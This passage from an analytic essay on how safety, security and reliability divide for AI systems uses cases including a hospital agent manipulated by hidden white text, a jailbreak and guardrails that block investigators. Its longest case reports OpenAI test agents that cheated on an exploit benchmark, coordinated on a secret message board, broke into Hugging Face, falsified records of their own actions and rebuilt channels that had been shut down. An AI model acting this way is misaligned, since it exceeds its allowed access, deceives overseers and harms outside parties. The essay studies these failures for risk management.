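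In this scheme, safety is a set of rules, and security is a condition under which testers check every rule. MLCommons argues that nobody can test an AI's security in isolation, because a test has to try to make the system break a particular rule, and the system may keep one rule and break another. The hospital's agent might refuse every hidden request for patient records but obey a hidden request to move a letter up the queue, and a single security score would hide that difference. This is a persuasive reason to stop treating security as a separate list of risks, at least when testing what an AI does. It applies less well to the stolen laptop, because the agent did nothing in that case.

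The map has the same weakness that Leveson found in dependability. An agent that treats a blank urgency field as routine follows its instructions in both columns, so it passes. The failure appears only if someone has written a product safety rule that seriously ill patients must not wait. MLCommons limits the map to testing before deployment and expects to extend it, so it doesn't claim that the map catches hazards no rule covers.

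The place of reliability has varied more than that of the other two categories. Li and Hankin treat it as the broader category, with safety and security as criteria for evaluating how reliable an industrial control system is. *Not All Anquan Is the Same* notes that ISO/IEC 27000, an international standard for information security, lists reliability among the additional properties that security may involve. ASECOLab, a security research group, leaves it out. Its three goals are liveness (good things eventually happen), safety against natural hazards, and security against intentional attacks. In a house, liveness means that people can sleep and cook, the door provides safety, and the lock provides security.

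In the same scheme, a text editor that crashes because of a bug has a safety failure, even though nobody is hurt and most engineers would call the editor unreliable. If the bug also lets an attacker install malware, the safety failure has led to a security failure. Liveness covers only part of reliability, since an agent that eventually books everyone an appointment satisfies liveness even if half the rankings are wrong.

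*Assurance of System Safety* treats safety and reliability claims as differing in strength. A formal safety property rules out a bad event entirely, while a reliability requirement usually allows it with some small probability. A proof that the agent never files a serious letter as routine would also prove that it does so less than once in a thousand letters, but the reverse doesn't hold. One claim implies the other only when both are about the same event. A proof that the agent never double-books a slot gives no information about its rankings.

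### One control problem

Leveson thinks separating safety from security causes trouble. She defines safety as freedom from losses, where a loss is any event that stakeholders want to avoid, such as a death, pollution, broken equipment, a failed mission or a damaged reputation. This definition doesn't mention causes, so it covers both deliberate and accidental harm. In her view, the engineers' job is to keep the whole system within certain limits, and for most of that work it matters little whether a mistake or an attacker would push it past them.

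She developed a hazard analysis method for this called STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis). One of her examples is the automatic braking of an airliner. The analysts start with the hazard that the aircraft doesn't slow down enough after landing. They then look for wrong or missing commands that could lead to it, such as the automatic brake failing to act after the pilots have switched it on. Next they ask why that could happen. The software might register the aircraft as already stopped, because the speed reading drops to zero for a moment while the anti-skid system works. It might also register the aircraft as still in the air, because the wheels are sliding on a wet runway and no touchdown signal has arrived.

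Engineers consider security only at this point, when they ask how an adversary could produce the same situation. An adversary could fake the wheel speed, delay the signal or cut the power to the sensors. Leveson concludes that security adds a few causes to the end of an analysis the engineers have to do anyway. The same remedy can also work against both accidents and attacks. The malicious program Stuxnet damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant by making them spin too fast, and she argues that a mechanical speed limiter would protect against that as well as against an operator's mistake.

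The hospital has remedies of this kind. If a nurse read every letter ranked urgent before the agent booked the slot, she would notice a minor complaint at the top of the queue, whether the model had misjudged it or hidden text had put it there. Leveson reports that her approach has done better than conventional methods in about a hundred comparisons, some of them experiments and some done by companies on their own systems, but she invented the method and so is not an independent source.

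People who have tried to add security to existing safety work describe a bigger job. Bloomfield and Netkachova examined how cyberattacks affect safety cases and found that a significant portion of the argument has to change, and in some instances the design and the engineering process too. Supply chain integrity and malicious events after deployment are two of the areas that need more scrutiny. Leveson could reply that these cases started from component failures, and that a better analysis would have needed fewer changes. But her extra question about the brakes doesn't by itself lead anyone to examine the company that made the sensor.

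A deeper problem is that probabilities estimated for accidents don't apply to attacks. Suppose the hospital has two independent checks on the rankings, and each misses one accidental error in a hundred. Together they miss one in ten thousand. But an attacker who knows how both checks work can write a letter that passes both, so multiplying the miss rates doesn't give the chance that an attack gets through. The list of causes might be the same for accidents and attacks, but the hospital can't use the same arithmetic to decide which causes it can accept.

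Kriaa notes that safety engineers widely accept probabilities but security engineers don't always. Her software tool uses them for both. An engineer draws the layout of an industrial plant, and the tool uses a stored catalogue of attacks and breakdowns to generate the sequences that could end in a given disaster, with an estimated probability for each. She tried it on a hydroelectric plant that stores energy by pumping water uphill. The attack probabilities are only as good as the assumptions about who is attacking, but the sequences are useful even without them, because they can combine a breakdown with an attack in a way that two separate teams might miss.

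Johnson and Kelly (2019), in *An Assurance Framework for Independent Co-assurance of Safety and Security*, object to unifying safety and security on practical grounds. The two disciplines have mismatched processes, vocabularies and philosophies, and specialists in each often lack information they need from the other. Methods that unify the two tend to ignore some of these difficulties, and Johnson and Kelly say none has been widely adopted, mainly because real systems are too complex. They propose that safety and security specialists keep their own methods and exchange information as they work. Menon and Vidalis add that the two fields use different techniques to assess threats and different criteria for accepting a risk.

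The hospital could resolve much of this disagreement by having its specialists agree on one list of losses to prevent, as Leveson wants, and then look for the causes separately. People who are good at imagining how a doctor might forget something are seldom good at imagining how someone might commit forgery.

They would still have to compare their remedies, because safety and security can require opposite behavior from the same machine. *In my Wish List, an Automated Tool for Fail-Secure Design Analysis* calls a system fault-tolerant if it still does its job when something breaks, fail-safe if it still meets its safety requirements, and fail-secure if it still meets its security requirements. If the program that checks staff passwords breaks down, a fail-secure design keeps the patient records locked, but a fail-safe design may have to open them because the nurse who takes over the letters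 needs to see which patients are already ill.

Li and Hankin describe such a conflict in a hypothetical pipeline. If sensors detect abnormal pressure, the pump and the valve must both switch off. If an attacker jams the connections that carry this command, a reflex action switches them off instead. The operators then install a security patch that accidentally blocks the reflex action, disabling the protection against an explosion. Li and Hankin detect such conflicts by listing which states of the pipeline are safe, unsafe, secure and insecure, and counting how many of these conditions hold before and after each change. If the safety score falls while the security score rises, the change needs review. Because the scores give every condition the same weight, they can't be used to resolve the conflicts they help detect.

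The hospital could make the same mistake with a filter that holds back letters with unusual formatting. It would catch letters with white text, but also every letter, including urgent ones, from a surgery that still uses an old template.

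## Hard cases that fit more than one category

### A referral letter with hidden instructions

The formatting filter is meant to catch patients who hide white text in their own referral letters. A patient who does this harms someone sicker, who has nothing to do with the hospital's computers. Qi and colleagues treat events like this as a causal chain in which an attacker breaks a security property of the system, the system behaves abnormally, and that behaviour damages the people or things around it. The case is therefore a security failure that causes a safety harm.

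The hospital's chain has five links, and a different person can break each of them.

| What happens | Category | Who can stop it | How |
|---|---|---|---|
| A letter with hidden text reaches the agent | Security | IT staff | Compare the text in the file with the text visible on the page |
| The model obeys the hidden text | Security and reliability | AI company | Train the model to ignore commands in documents |
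| The agent books an urgent slot for a minor complaint | Reliability | Nurse | Read every letter ranked urgent before the booking |
| A sicker patient finds no urgent slot left | Safety | Clinic manager | Keep a few slots free for late cases |
| Her illness gets worse while she waits | Safety | Family doctor | Ask her to ring if her symptoms change |

A security failure doesn't always lead to harm, as Qi and colleagues point out. If a patient tricks a hospital's AI system into giving them an urgent slot in a week with slots to spare, nobody loses anything. If slots run out in three weeks out of ten, a single cheat displaces somebody at most 30% of the time. But if the trick spreads through an online forum and many patients use it in the same week, they fill the slots themselves and almost certainly displace someone. The hospital can therefore use its own records to estimate how often a successful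 attack causes harm only while attacks are rare.

The direction rule puts the incoming text under security and the outgoing harm under safety. The intent rule should put both under security, since an attack caused the harm, but Lin and colleagues don't apply it that way. They call the hijacking of a self-driving car a security breach and the resulting crash a safety failure, although their definition of safety covers only unintended harm and the hijacker may well have wanted a crash. The crash fits that definition only if "unintended" means unintended by the people who built or run the car.

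The white text is even harder to classify. The patient meant to trick the agent but probably never thought about who was behind him in the queue, so he intended the act but not the harm. The case belongs to security if the rule applies to the act, but it is an accident and belongs to safety if the rule applies to the harmful consequences, as in Karanikas's summary of Burns, McDermid and Dobson.

The two classifications call for different responses once somebody discovers the letter. Security staff would keep it as evidence, search older letters for white text and try to find out whether other patients know the trick. Safety staff would look for the patient who lost her slot and get her another one. Helping her is more urgent, but the IT staff are likely to notice the problem first, and if they only remove the white text and close the matter, she will still be without a new slot.

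Lin and colleagues also warn of a cycle in which fixing one weakness opens another. If the nurse reads only the letters ranked urgent, somebody with a grudge could tamper with another patient's letter so that the agent ranks it routine, and nobody would read it.

### A jailbreak that yields useless bomb instructions

A guardrail is a trained refusal or a filter that keeps a model from answering certain requests. Suppose a user gets past a chatbot's guardrails and obtains bomb instructions too naive for anyone to use. Qi and colleagues concede to critics of jailbreak research that such answers pose a moderate danger, but they regard the guardrail as a critical property of the system, which the attack has broken.

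In security terms, a jailbreak is a loss of integrity, and it is complete as soon as the model answers, whatever the user does with the text. Researchers can therefore count an attack on guardrails as successful if the model complies, without estimating how much damage each answer could do. Qi and colleagues want developers to learn to defend guardrails before more powerful models make the hazards worse.

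Cryptographers call a cipher broken once somebody finds a method faster than trying every key, even if the method would take longer than the age of the universe. In 2011 researchers found a method that cut the work of breaking AES, a cipher that protects much of the world's internet traffic, to roughly a quarter. Nobody had to stop using AES, because the remaining work was still far too much to carry out.

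The AES example also supports the critics, because it shows that a security failure can be real but not worth much money to repair. Lin and colleagues say security involves an asset of value, an adversary and a vulnerability. The jailbreak clearly has an adversary and a vulnerability, but a guardrail is valuable mainly because of the harm it prevents, and here there was none to prevent. The best reply is that the same guardrail usually protects many answers. A trick that produces a useless bomb recipe may also produce working malicious code, so a harmless jailbreak is evidence that dangerous ones may be possible.

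Guardrails can also block legitimate work, which a developer can overlook by treating every jailbreak as a defeat. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company, which hosts AI models and datasets, investigated a break-in that July. Its staff wanted AI models to analyse a log of more than 17,000 actions by the intruder. They first tried commercial models, but the providers' guardrails could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker and blocked the requests. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, a model whose weights anyone can download, and ran it on their own computers. Hugging Face adds that this is not an argument against safety measures on commercial models.

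Under the direction rule, the jailbreak is only a security failure, because the user manipulated the model but the output was not harmful. The intent rule gives the same result if the user was trying to defeat the guardrail. The jailbreak is also a reliability failure, because the model did what its developer had trained it not to do. It is a safety failure only if the answer is good enough to cause harm.

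When a jailbreak gets a model to explain how to make explosives, classing the failure as security or safety determines who should test the model. Security testing needs skilled attackers to measure how often the model complies. Safety testing needs explosives experts to judge whether its answers would help a novice more than a library would. A developer with only attackers can't tell which jailbreaks matter most, and one with only explosives experts may ignore a weak guardrail until it protects a more capable model.

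A guardrail that attackers can get past may still be useful, because it keeps ordinary users from coming across toxic text by accident. Qi and colleagues cite a 2019 study in which a defence that attackers had already beaten still made an image classifier much better at handling ordinary image distortions.

### CrowdStrike's faulty update

CrowdStrike sells Falcon, a program that watches a company's computers for signs of attack. On 19 July 2024 it sent a routine update to help Falcon recognise a new attack technique, and Windows computers that received it crashed. Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million machines, less than 1% of all Windows computers, but many of them belonged to airlines, banks and hospitals. Airlines cancelled more than 5,000 flights that day, and in England the outage disabled an appointment and records system that many family doctors use.

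CrowdStrike traced the crash to its own mistake. The update contained a detection pattern with 21 fields, but Falcon supplied only 20 values to compare with them. Earlier patterns had accepted anything in the last field, so the mismatch had gone unnoticed for months. The new pattern was the first to need the missing value. Falcon tried to read it from beyond the end of the list, which crashed the whole computer because part of Falcon runs in the core of Windows. Dependability engineers would call the mismatch the fault, the invalid read the error and the crash the failure.

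CrowdStrike's chief executive, George Kurtz, said on the day of the outage that it was not a security incident or a cyberattack. That is correct if security covers only intentional harm, but not if it means confidentiality, integrity and availability, because authorized users could not use their computers.

The direction rule can classify a failure only after someone chooses the system's boundary. From CrowdStrike's side, its product harmed its customers and their passengers and patients, so the outage was a safety failure. An airline that regards CrowdStrike as an outside supplier was harmed from outside, so for that airline it was a security failure. An airline that counts Falcon as part of its own system had an internal breakdown, which is plainly a reliability failure, though the direction rule can't classify it.

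In the first hour, customers had no good way to tell whether they were facing an attack or a faulty update, and the two call for different responses. A hospital under attack should disconnect its machines and preserve them as evidence, while a hospital with a faulty update should get them running again as fast as possible. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many of the crashed computers crashed again whenever they restarted and couldn't receive the correction. Staff had to go from machine to machine and delete the file by hand. Criminals soon sent phishing emails and set up websites that offered false repairs, so the accident also created security risks.

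Reliability engineers would prevent a repeat by sending each update to a small group first, but a security company has some reason to dislike the delay. Attackers may use a new technique immediately, so Falcon's customers want protection against it quickly. If CrowdStrike had sent this update to 1% of the affected machines and waited an hour, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million, but the other 99% would have spent that hour without protection against the new technique. CrowdStrike has since adopted staged releases and given customers more control over when they receive such updates. People who think of security only as defence against attackers could easily overlook this trade-off, because the dangerous file came from the security company itself.

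### An urgency score that meets its target

A system can also cause harm without an attacker or a fault like CrowdStrike's. Suppose that, after the problem with blank urgency fields, the hospital has the model score every letter from its full text. The specification requires the agent to rank at least 90% of serious cases as urgent. Later the hospital reviews 1,000 letters about patients who turned out to be seriously ill.

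| Origin of the letters | Serious cases | Ranked urgent | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poorest district | 200 | 132 (66%) | 68 |
| Rest of the town | 800 | 768 (96%) | 32 |
| Whole town | 1,000 | 900 (90%) | 100 |

The agent meets its specification, but the poorest district accounts for a fifth of the serious cases and more than two thirds of the misses. The overworked doctors there write short letters, which give the model less information.

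In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues published a study of a program that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. The program predicted how much each patient's treatment would cost, and did so about equally well for Black and white patients. But less money had gone to Black patients than to white patients who were just as ill, so a low predicted cost did not mean good health. The researchers calculated that removing the disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those chosen for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

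Both rules put the urgency score under safety, because the system harms people outside it and nobody intended the harm. Lin and colleagues use bias in medical AI as their example of a system that can be secure and still unsafe. The agent is reliable by its written specification, and a supplier whose contract contained only the 90% target could show that it had met the target. But a seriously ill patient in the poorest district has a one in three chance of being ranked wrongly, and she would reasonably call the agent unreliable.

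Whoever set the target is therefore the one who has to act. Requiring 90% in every district would expose the problem, but it wouldn't give the model the information missing from short letters. The hospital could rank short letters higher, which would catch more serious cases but also send more healthy people to urgent slots. It could also ask the district's doctors to use a form that prompts them for warning signs, or have the nurse phone the surgery when a letter is very short. These remedies all take somebody's time, and the last two require changes outside the agent. More attack testing or more consistent rankings would not narrow the gap.

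A safety problem can also lead to a security problem. Lin and colleagues note that attackers may exploit a predictable bias. Once patients notice that long letters do better, someone with a minor complaint may persuade his doctor to add a few paragraphs, or add them himself, without using any hidden text. The patients who lose their slots are likely to be those whose doctors write briefly, so the attack makes the existing unfairness worse.

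### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

The intruder whose log Hugging Face struggled to analyse was a group of AI agents that OpenAI was testing. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well they can exploit software flaws. OpenAI wanted to measure the models' full abilities, so it ran them with fewer safeguards than its customers get. A research model that OpenAI never planned to release did most of the damage, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers can use, played a smaller part.

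OpenAI meant each agent to work alone. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them communicated through a message board that agents had improvised. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many of the agents had impossible tasks. Before the incident, no OpenAI model had solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that came up on the board.

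METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. Many already had the right answers through cheating, but they expected the scorer to check how they got them. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't, so the attack could not have improved their results.

Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts and left much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their text, although METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions without a note. The number of messages is fairly solid evidence, but the motives of the agents in the transcripts are a matter of interpretation, even though their written reasoning is available.

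The agents attacked Hugging Face's systems for about two and a half days. They gained administrator access to several groups of servers and took passwords and a limited amount of private data. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that they opened five customer datasets, which seemed related to such tests, and that Hugging Face found no effect on other customers' models or data. Hugging Face rebuilt the affected machines, replaced its passwords and reported the incident to the police. The agents also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters on 19 July. On 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model.

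For Hugging Face, this was a security breach by almost any definition, since an outside intruder took confidential data. For OpenAI, it was a safety failure under the direction rule, because the company's system harmed somebody else. CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, a trade press article about the company's technical report, gives OpenAI's conclusion that alignment failed as much as security did. The incident was also a reliability failure, because the agents departed from their assigned tasks.

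Lin and colleagues list only people as adversaries, such as criminals, state-sponsored hackers and malicious insiders, and they class misaligned objectives as a safety problem. No human directed the attack on Hugging Face, so a strict reading of the intent rule would make it a safety accident, even for Hugging Face. Yet the company had to close the same weaknesses and replace the same passwords as after any break-in, and it had to do so before anyone knew whose agents had broken in.

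### Whether a system can be its own adversary

OpenAI's agents did much of what security engineers expect of an adversary. After OpenAI rebuilt the service that had carried an earlier message board, agents set up a new board. They also looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and METR found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. The agents qualify as adversaries if the term covers "something" as well as "someone", and Avižienis and colleagues did count malicious software.

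Treating the agents as an adversary changes how the risk of escape is calculated. Suppose each of 1,200 agents has one chance in a thousand of finding a way out. If their attempts are independent, there is a 70% chance that at least one gets out, but on average only about one does. If that agent can tell the others how, all 1,200 may get out. Accident statistics for single agents would not reflect this risk. In its technical report, OpenAI concludes that defenders should no longer assume that sophisticated attacks need continuous human direction, and recommends several overlapping, independent controls.

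An adversary doesn't need a hostile aim. The patient with the white text only wants an early appointment, but he counts as an adversary because he works around the hospital's defences. The same reasoning applies to the agents, which were trying to pass a test. Some left the message board after noting that the others were doing something unethical. Another hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems without authorisation, then went ahead when a fellow agent posted "GO". The people who design the containment only need to know whether the agents will search for its weak points. They don't have to answer the philosophical question of whether an AI agent can do this deliberately in the human sense.

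A more serious objection is that calling the agents an adversary can make their owner look like a victim instead of the party responsible. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction. It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", alleging that OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK cautions that this doesn't mean 80 successful attacks, and no court has tested the allegations. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

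The history of the incident partly supports the objection. In late May, an OpenAI team noticed messages between agents, as well as forbidden internet access. CyberScoop reports that a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on 27 June but the run continued. OpenAI accepts that it should have responded faster to some early signs. Still, engineers can plan for a model that behaves like an adversary, and the company that built it remains responsible if it escapes their controls.

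A developer can also change how its own model behaves, which it cannot do with outside attackers. OpenAI's response includes security measures, such as stricter isolation and monitoring, as well as training that rewards agents for stopping when a task is broken and teaches them to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents. If the company had classed the incident only as a security failure, it might have improved isolation and monitoring without training the model to stop looking for ways out. Treating it only as an alignment failure would have left the old security measures in place for the next model with an unexpected flaw.

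OpenAI reports that agents can be more than a hundred times less likely to attack infrastructure during the test when they run with the software and standing instructions that ChatGPT's customers get. This supports the prediction of Qi and colleagues that the harm that safeguards hold back would grow. However, the company measured the effect itself, after the event, and the result doesn't show how well the safeguards would withstand someone trying to remove them. A hundredfold reduction, applied crudely to the 700 attackers, would still leave seven, and one of them could have posted its discoveries for others to use.

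### Whose boundary

The category in these cases depends heavily on who draws the system's boundary and where. OpenAI's agents are the clearest example. If the system is everything OpenAI runs, including the agents, the attack on Hugging Face is a safety failure. If the system is Hugging Face, the same attack is a security failure. If the system is OpenAI's research computers without the agents, the break-in of 19 July is also a security failure, because the company's own model counts as an outsider.

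The classification of the other cases also depends on where the system's boundary is drawn. A jailbreak counts as a breach only if the guardrail is part of the system the developer has undertaken to protect. If the system ends at the agent, the urgency score is sound. If it also includes the surgeries that write the letters, the referral process is failing in one district, and the hospital has a reason to send those surgeries a better form. If the boundary takes in the whole health service, the patient with the white text and the patient he displaces are both inside it, and the direction rule no longer classifies the harm.

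People have an interest in where the boundary goes because it influences who pays. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights in the days after the CrowdStrike update and sued the company, treating the damage as harm from a supplier. CrowdStrike argued that a weakness already inside the airline, its outdated computers, had slowed Delta's recovery.

Different boundaries can keep two organisations from noticing that they are dealing with the same event. Hugging Face announced a break-in on 16 July 2026 without knowing who was responsible. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether its own data was affected. On 19 July an alert led OpenAI to investigate odd behaviour in its research systems, with no sign of a link to Hugging Face. The companies made the connection on 20 July, when OpenAI found Hugging Face passwords among its agents' files and Hugging Face confirmed that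 it had already replaced two of them after the break-in.

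## How standards, regulators and sectors divide the work

OpenAI and Hugging Face took four days to discover that they were dealing with the same event. Official schemes for managing AI risk could prevent some of this confusion, because organisations that adopt the same scheme start from the same list of categories. But governments, standards bodies and research institutes have published several schemes with different lists. Under most of them, hidden text in a referral letter would count as some form of security problem. They differ more on the blank urgency field, which one of them probably would not cover.

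### NIST's separate characteristics

NIST's *AI RMF 1.0*, a voluntary framework published in January 2023, lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. Three of them correspond to the three categories: "valid and reliable", "safe", and "secure and resilient". The other four concern accountability, explainability, privacy and fairness.

NIST takes its definition of reliability from an international standard. A reliable item can "perform as required, without failure, for a given time interval, under given conditions". The formula R(t) expresses the same idea. NIST pairs reliability with validity, which means evidence that the system meets the requirements of a specific intended use. This partly answers Leveson's objection that reliable systems can be dangerous. An agent that files every letter with a blank urgency field as routine is reliable, but the hospital couldn't show that it is valid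 for deciding who needs to be seen first.

NIST calls "valid and reliable" a necessary condition of trustworthiness, and its diagram shows it as the base for the other characteristics. Leveson holds that reliability isn't necessary for safety. The two claims are compatible because trustworthiness requires more than safety. For example, a smoke alarm that goes off when someone makes toast still warns of fires, but its owner will stop trusting it.

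"Secure and resilient" covers more than defence against attackers. NIST defines "secure" by the usual properties of confidentiality, integrity and availability. A system is resilient if it can withstand unexpected adverse events and, where necessary, lose functions gradually and safely. The category therefore includes the burst pipe that floods the calendar server as well as the thief. NIST also says resilience covers abuse and misuse of the model, so the fraudster's deposit letters could count too.

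The framework asks organisations to do something different for each characteristic:

| Characteristic | What the organisation should do |
|---|---|
| Valid and reliable | Demonstrate it, and document how far the evidence holds outside the conditions in which developers built the system |
| Safe | Check regularly for safety risks, demonstrate that the remaining risk is within the organisation's tolerance, and show that the system can fail safely when it works beyond the limits of its knowledge |
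| Secure and resilient | Evaluate and document it |

The wording for security is the weakest. A hospital would satisfy the last row by finding that 3% of injection attacks succeed and recording the result. NIST doesn't explain the difference in wording, but it may be sensible, since nobody can demonstrate that a system will resist attacks that don't exist yet. Another part of the framework does require a decision on whether to go ahead with the system and a planned response to every high-priority risk.

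The rows also overlap. NIST wants safety metrics to reflect reliability and robustness, as well as how quickly people respond when the system fails. It acknowledges that the characteristics can conflict and says measurement can reveal these conflicts but not resolve them.

The 2023 text is still current. In August 2026, NIST said the revision that the White House ordered was in progress. The 2023 definitions of reliability, safety and security mention none of the subjects the White House wants removed, though the revision could still change them.

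NIST is considering a different division for incident response. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that the agency plans to update its main guide to responding to computer incidents. Part A would cover cybersecurity incidents involving AI, and a possible Part B would cover harm from misuse, malfunction or other unintended actions. A separate document would offer voluntary principles for cases where highly capable agents go beyond their assigned tasks during training and testing.

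In the attack on Hugging Face, for example, Hugging Face would turn to Part A because an intruder broke into its servers, while OpenAI would need the document on agents. This suits the different work the two companies had to do, but each would have guidance on only its own half of the event. The plan would work better if each document included instructions on when to contact the other side.

### Fraunhofer's assessment catalogue

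NIST leaves the details of testing to the organisation. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023), from the German research institute Fraunhofer IAIS, gives developers and outside assessors a step-by-step procedure. First published in German in 2021, it covers six dimensions: fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection.

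Reliability has a chapter of its own, but safety and security share one. German's single word for both is probably part of the reason.

An assessor first describes the AI application and marks its boundary with the larger system. In a self-driving car, for example, the application might be the software that recognises pedestrians. Programs that check its output for consistency belong to the application, but the program that plans the route doesn't. For each dimension, the assessor then works out how much protection the application needs, identifies the risks, sets objectives and chooses criteria for judging whether the application meets them. The developer has to show what it has done about the data, the AI component, the software around it and its daily operation. Finally, the assessor judges each dimension and then the application as a whole.

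The reliability chapter divides the work into five risk areas. The hospital's assessor might ask the following questions:

| Risk area | Question for the booking agent |
|---|---|
| Ordinary cases | How often does it rank typical letters correctly, and do the test letters resemble the real ones? |
| Robustness | Does the ranking change if a surgery uses a new template? |
| Catching errors | Does any program notice an impossible ranking before the agent books the slot? |
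| Uncertainty | Is its confidence lower when it is wrong? |
| Control of dynamics | Who would notice if letters gradually changed and the agent got worse? |

The last area covers two kinds of change. In concept drift, the outside world changes so that the application no longer suits it, as when doctors start to use a new name for a disease. In model drift, the model keeps learning during use and performs worse as a result.

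In the safety and security chapter, the assessor looks at functional safety, which means preventing AI failures from hurting people, and at whether attacks or faults could damage the application's integrity or availability. Leaks of personal or business information come under data protection. A stolen copy of the patients' letters would therefore be a data protection failure in this catalogue, but a security failure for Avižienis and colleagues.

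Poretschkin and colleagues limit the catalogue to AI-specific risks because it is meant to supplement existing certification. They leave out hardware security and the quality of ordinary code. In the safety and security dimension, they also leave out risks from the software around the AI and risks that exist even when the application runs without error.

That last exclusion matters for the hospital because the agent makes no error when it follows its instruction about blank fields, so an assessor who relied on the safety and security chapter would have no reason to ask about the instruction. The exclusion assumes that a conventional safety analysis will catch such a hazard. A factory with safety engineers may be able to rely on this, but a hospital IT department that hires one assessor for its new agent may not know that it needs a second analysis.

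### Three standards for cars

The car industry has separate standards for hazards caused by a malfunction, hazards that arise without one, and attacks. If a car with automatic braking stops hard on a clear motorway and the car behind hits it, the relevant standard depends on which of the three caused the braking.

| Cause | Standard | Closest category |
|---|---|---|
| A short circuit in the brake controller | ISO 26262 (functional safety) | Reliability and safety |
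| A radar that works as specified but takes a metal sign for a stationary car | ISO 21448 (safety of the intended functionality) | Safety |
| A false braking command that somebody sends through the car's mobile connection | ISO/SAE 21434 (cybersecurity engineering) | Security |

The current edition of ISO 26262, from 2018, covers hazards caused by malfunctions in a car's electrical and electronic systems. Engineers rate each hazard for severity (up to 3), for exposure, meaning how often the car is in a situation where the malfunction would be dangerous (up to 4), and for how hard the harm would be for drivers to avoid (up to 3). If all three ratings are at least 1, the standard's table gives the same result as adding them. A total of 10 puts the hazard in level D, which has the strictest requirements, 9 in level C, 8 in B and 7 in A. Lower totals require only ordinary quality control.

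Sudden full braking on a motorway could score 3 + 4 + 3 = 10. The target for level D is that random hardware faults cause the dangerous event less than once in 100 million hours. At that rate, a million cars that each run for 300 hours a year would have at most about three such failures a year in total. For software mistakes, the standard prescribes methods for writing and testing the code rather than a target failure rate.

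ISO 21448 (2022) covers hazards that arise even when every part of a car works. Engineers sort driving situations by whether they are hazardous and whether anyone knows about them. They try to make the known hazards rarer and to find the unknown ones, mostly by driving and simulation. In 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Its software detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept reclassifying her, and each time it lost track of where she was heading. US investigators found that the design didn't allow for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. They also blamed the human safety driver, who wasn't watching the road.

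Under ISO/SAE 21434 (2021), engineers assess what an attacker could do and how much this would harm safety, finances, the car's operation and privacy. They then judge how feasible the attack is from factors such as the time, skill and equipment it takes. They don't estimate how often it will happen, because that would treat an attacker like a random fault. In 2015 two researchers took control of a Jeep over its mobile connection and cut its transmission on a motorway, and the manufacturer recalled 1.4 million vehicles.

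The standards divide risks more cleanly than the three categories do, because they sort dangerous events by cause, but they don't match the categories one for one. ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 are both safety standards, the first for hazards caused by malfunctions and the second for hazards that arise without one. A car that won't start is unreliable, but it mostly falls outside ISO 26262 because nobody is in danger. The cybersecurity standard is broader than the other two because it also covers theft and loss of privacy.

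Some cases still don't fit clearly under one standard. ISO 21448 covers misuse that a manufacturer could reasonably foresee, such as a driver who stops paying attention, but excludes deliberate tampering. Some drivers have hung weights on their steering wheels to make the car detect a hand. Engineers could classify this as either misuse or tampering, because it is foreseeable but also deliberately deceives the car, and the cybersecurity team may not think of the car's owner as an attacker.

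Machine learning makes the line between the first two standards harder to draw. A neural network's failure to recognise a pedestrian in fog is a malfunction only if its specification required it to recognise that pedestrian. Nobody can list every pedestrian in every kind of weather, so engineers usually treat such errors as design limits under ISO 21448. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers both malfunctions and design limits for AI in road vehicles.

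### Power stations, waterworks and pipelines

AI can also harm operators of critical infrastructure that don't use it. The Department of Homeland Security's 2024 guidelines, *Mitigating AI Risk*, sort the risks into attacks that use AI, attacks on AI systems, and failures in the design and implementation of AI. A phishing email that a criminal writes with a chatbot and sends to a waterworks engineer belongs to the first group, whether or not the waterworks uses AI.

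The three-part scheme has no obvious place for this criminal. He isn't attacking an AI system, and the waterworks isn't running one that harms anybody. By the direction rule, the email is a security problem for the waterworks' computers and a safety problem for the company behind the chatbot. The DHS groups are more useful to an operator because they start from what the operator has to protect. But they put every accident in the third group, including those caused by badly designed or unreliable control programs, so they don't help separate safety from reliability.

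The guidelines are voluntary, and DHS issued them under an order by President Biden that President Trump revoked in January 2025. NIST has since been drafting a Cyber AI Profile that is divided similarly. According to ExecutiveGov, the profile's three focus areas are AI security, defence with the help of AI, and countering attacks that use AI. The profile has no counterpart to DHS's third group because its subject is cybersecurity.

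In December 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies, including those of six other countries, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computers that run physical processes, such as opening a dam's gates or adding chemicals to a city's water.

To avoid confusion, CISA's document uses "safety" only for physical safety, the prevention of harm to people or property by the machinery. "Security" has its usual meaning, which covers properties such as confidentiality, integrity and availability. Under these definitions, a biased decision about whose water to cut off first would be a safety failure only if it led to physical harm.

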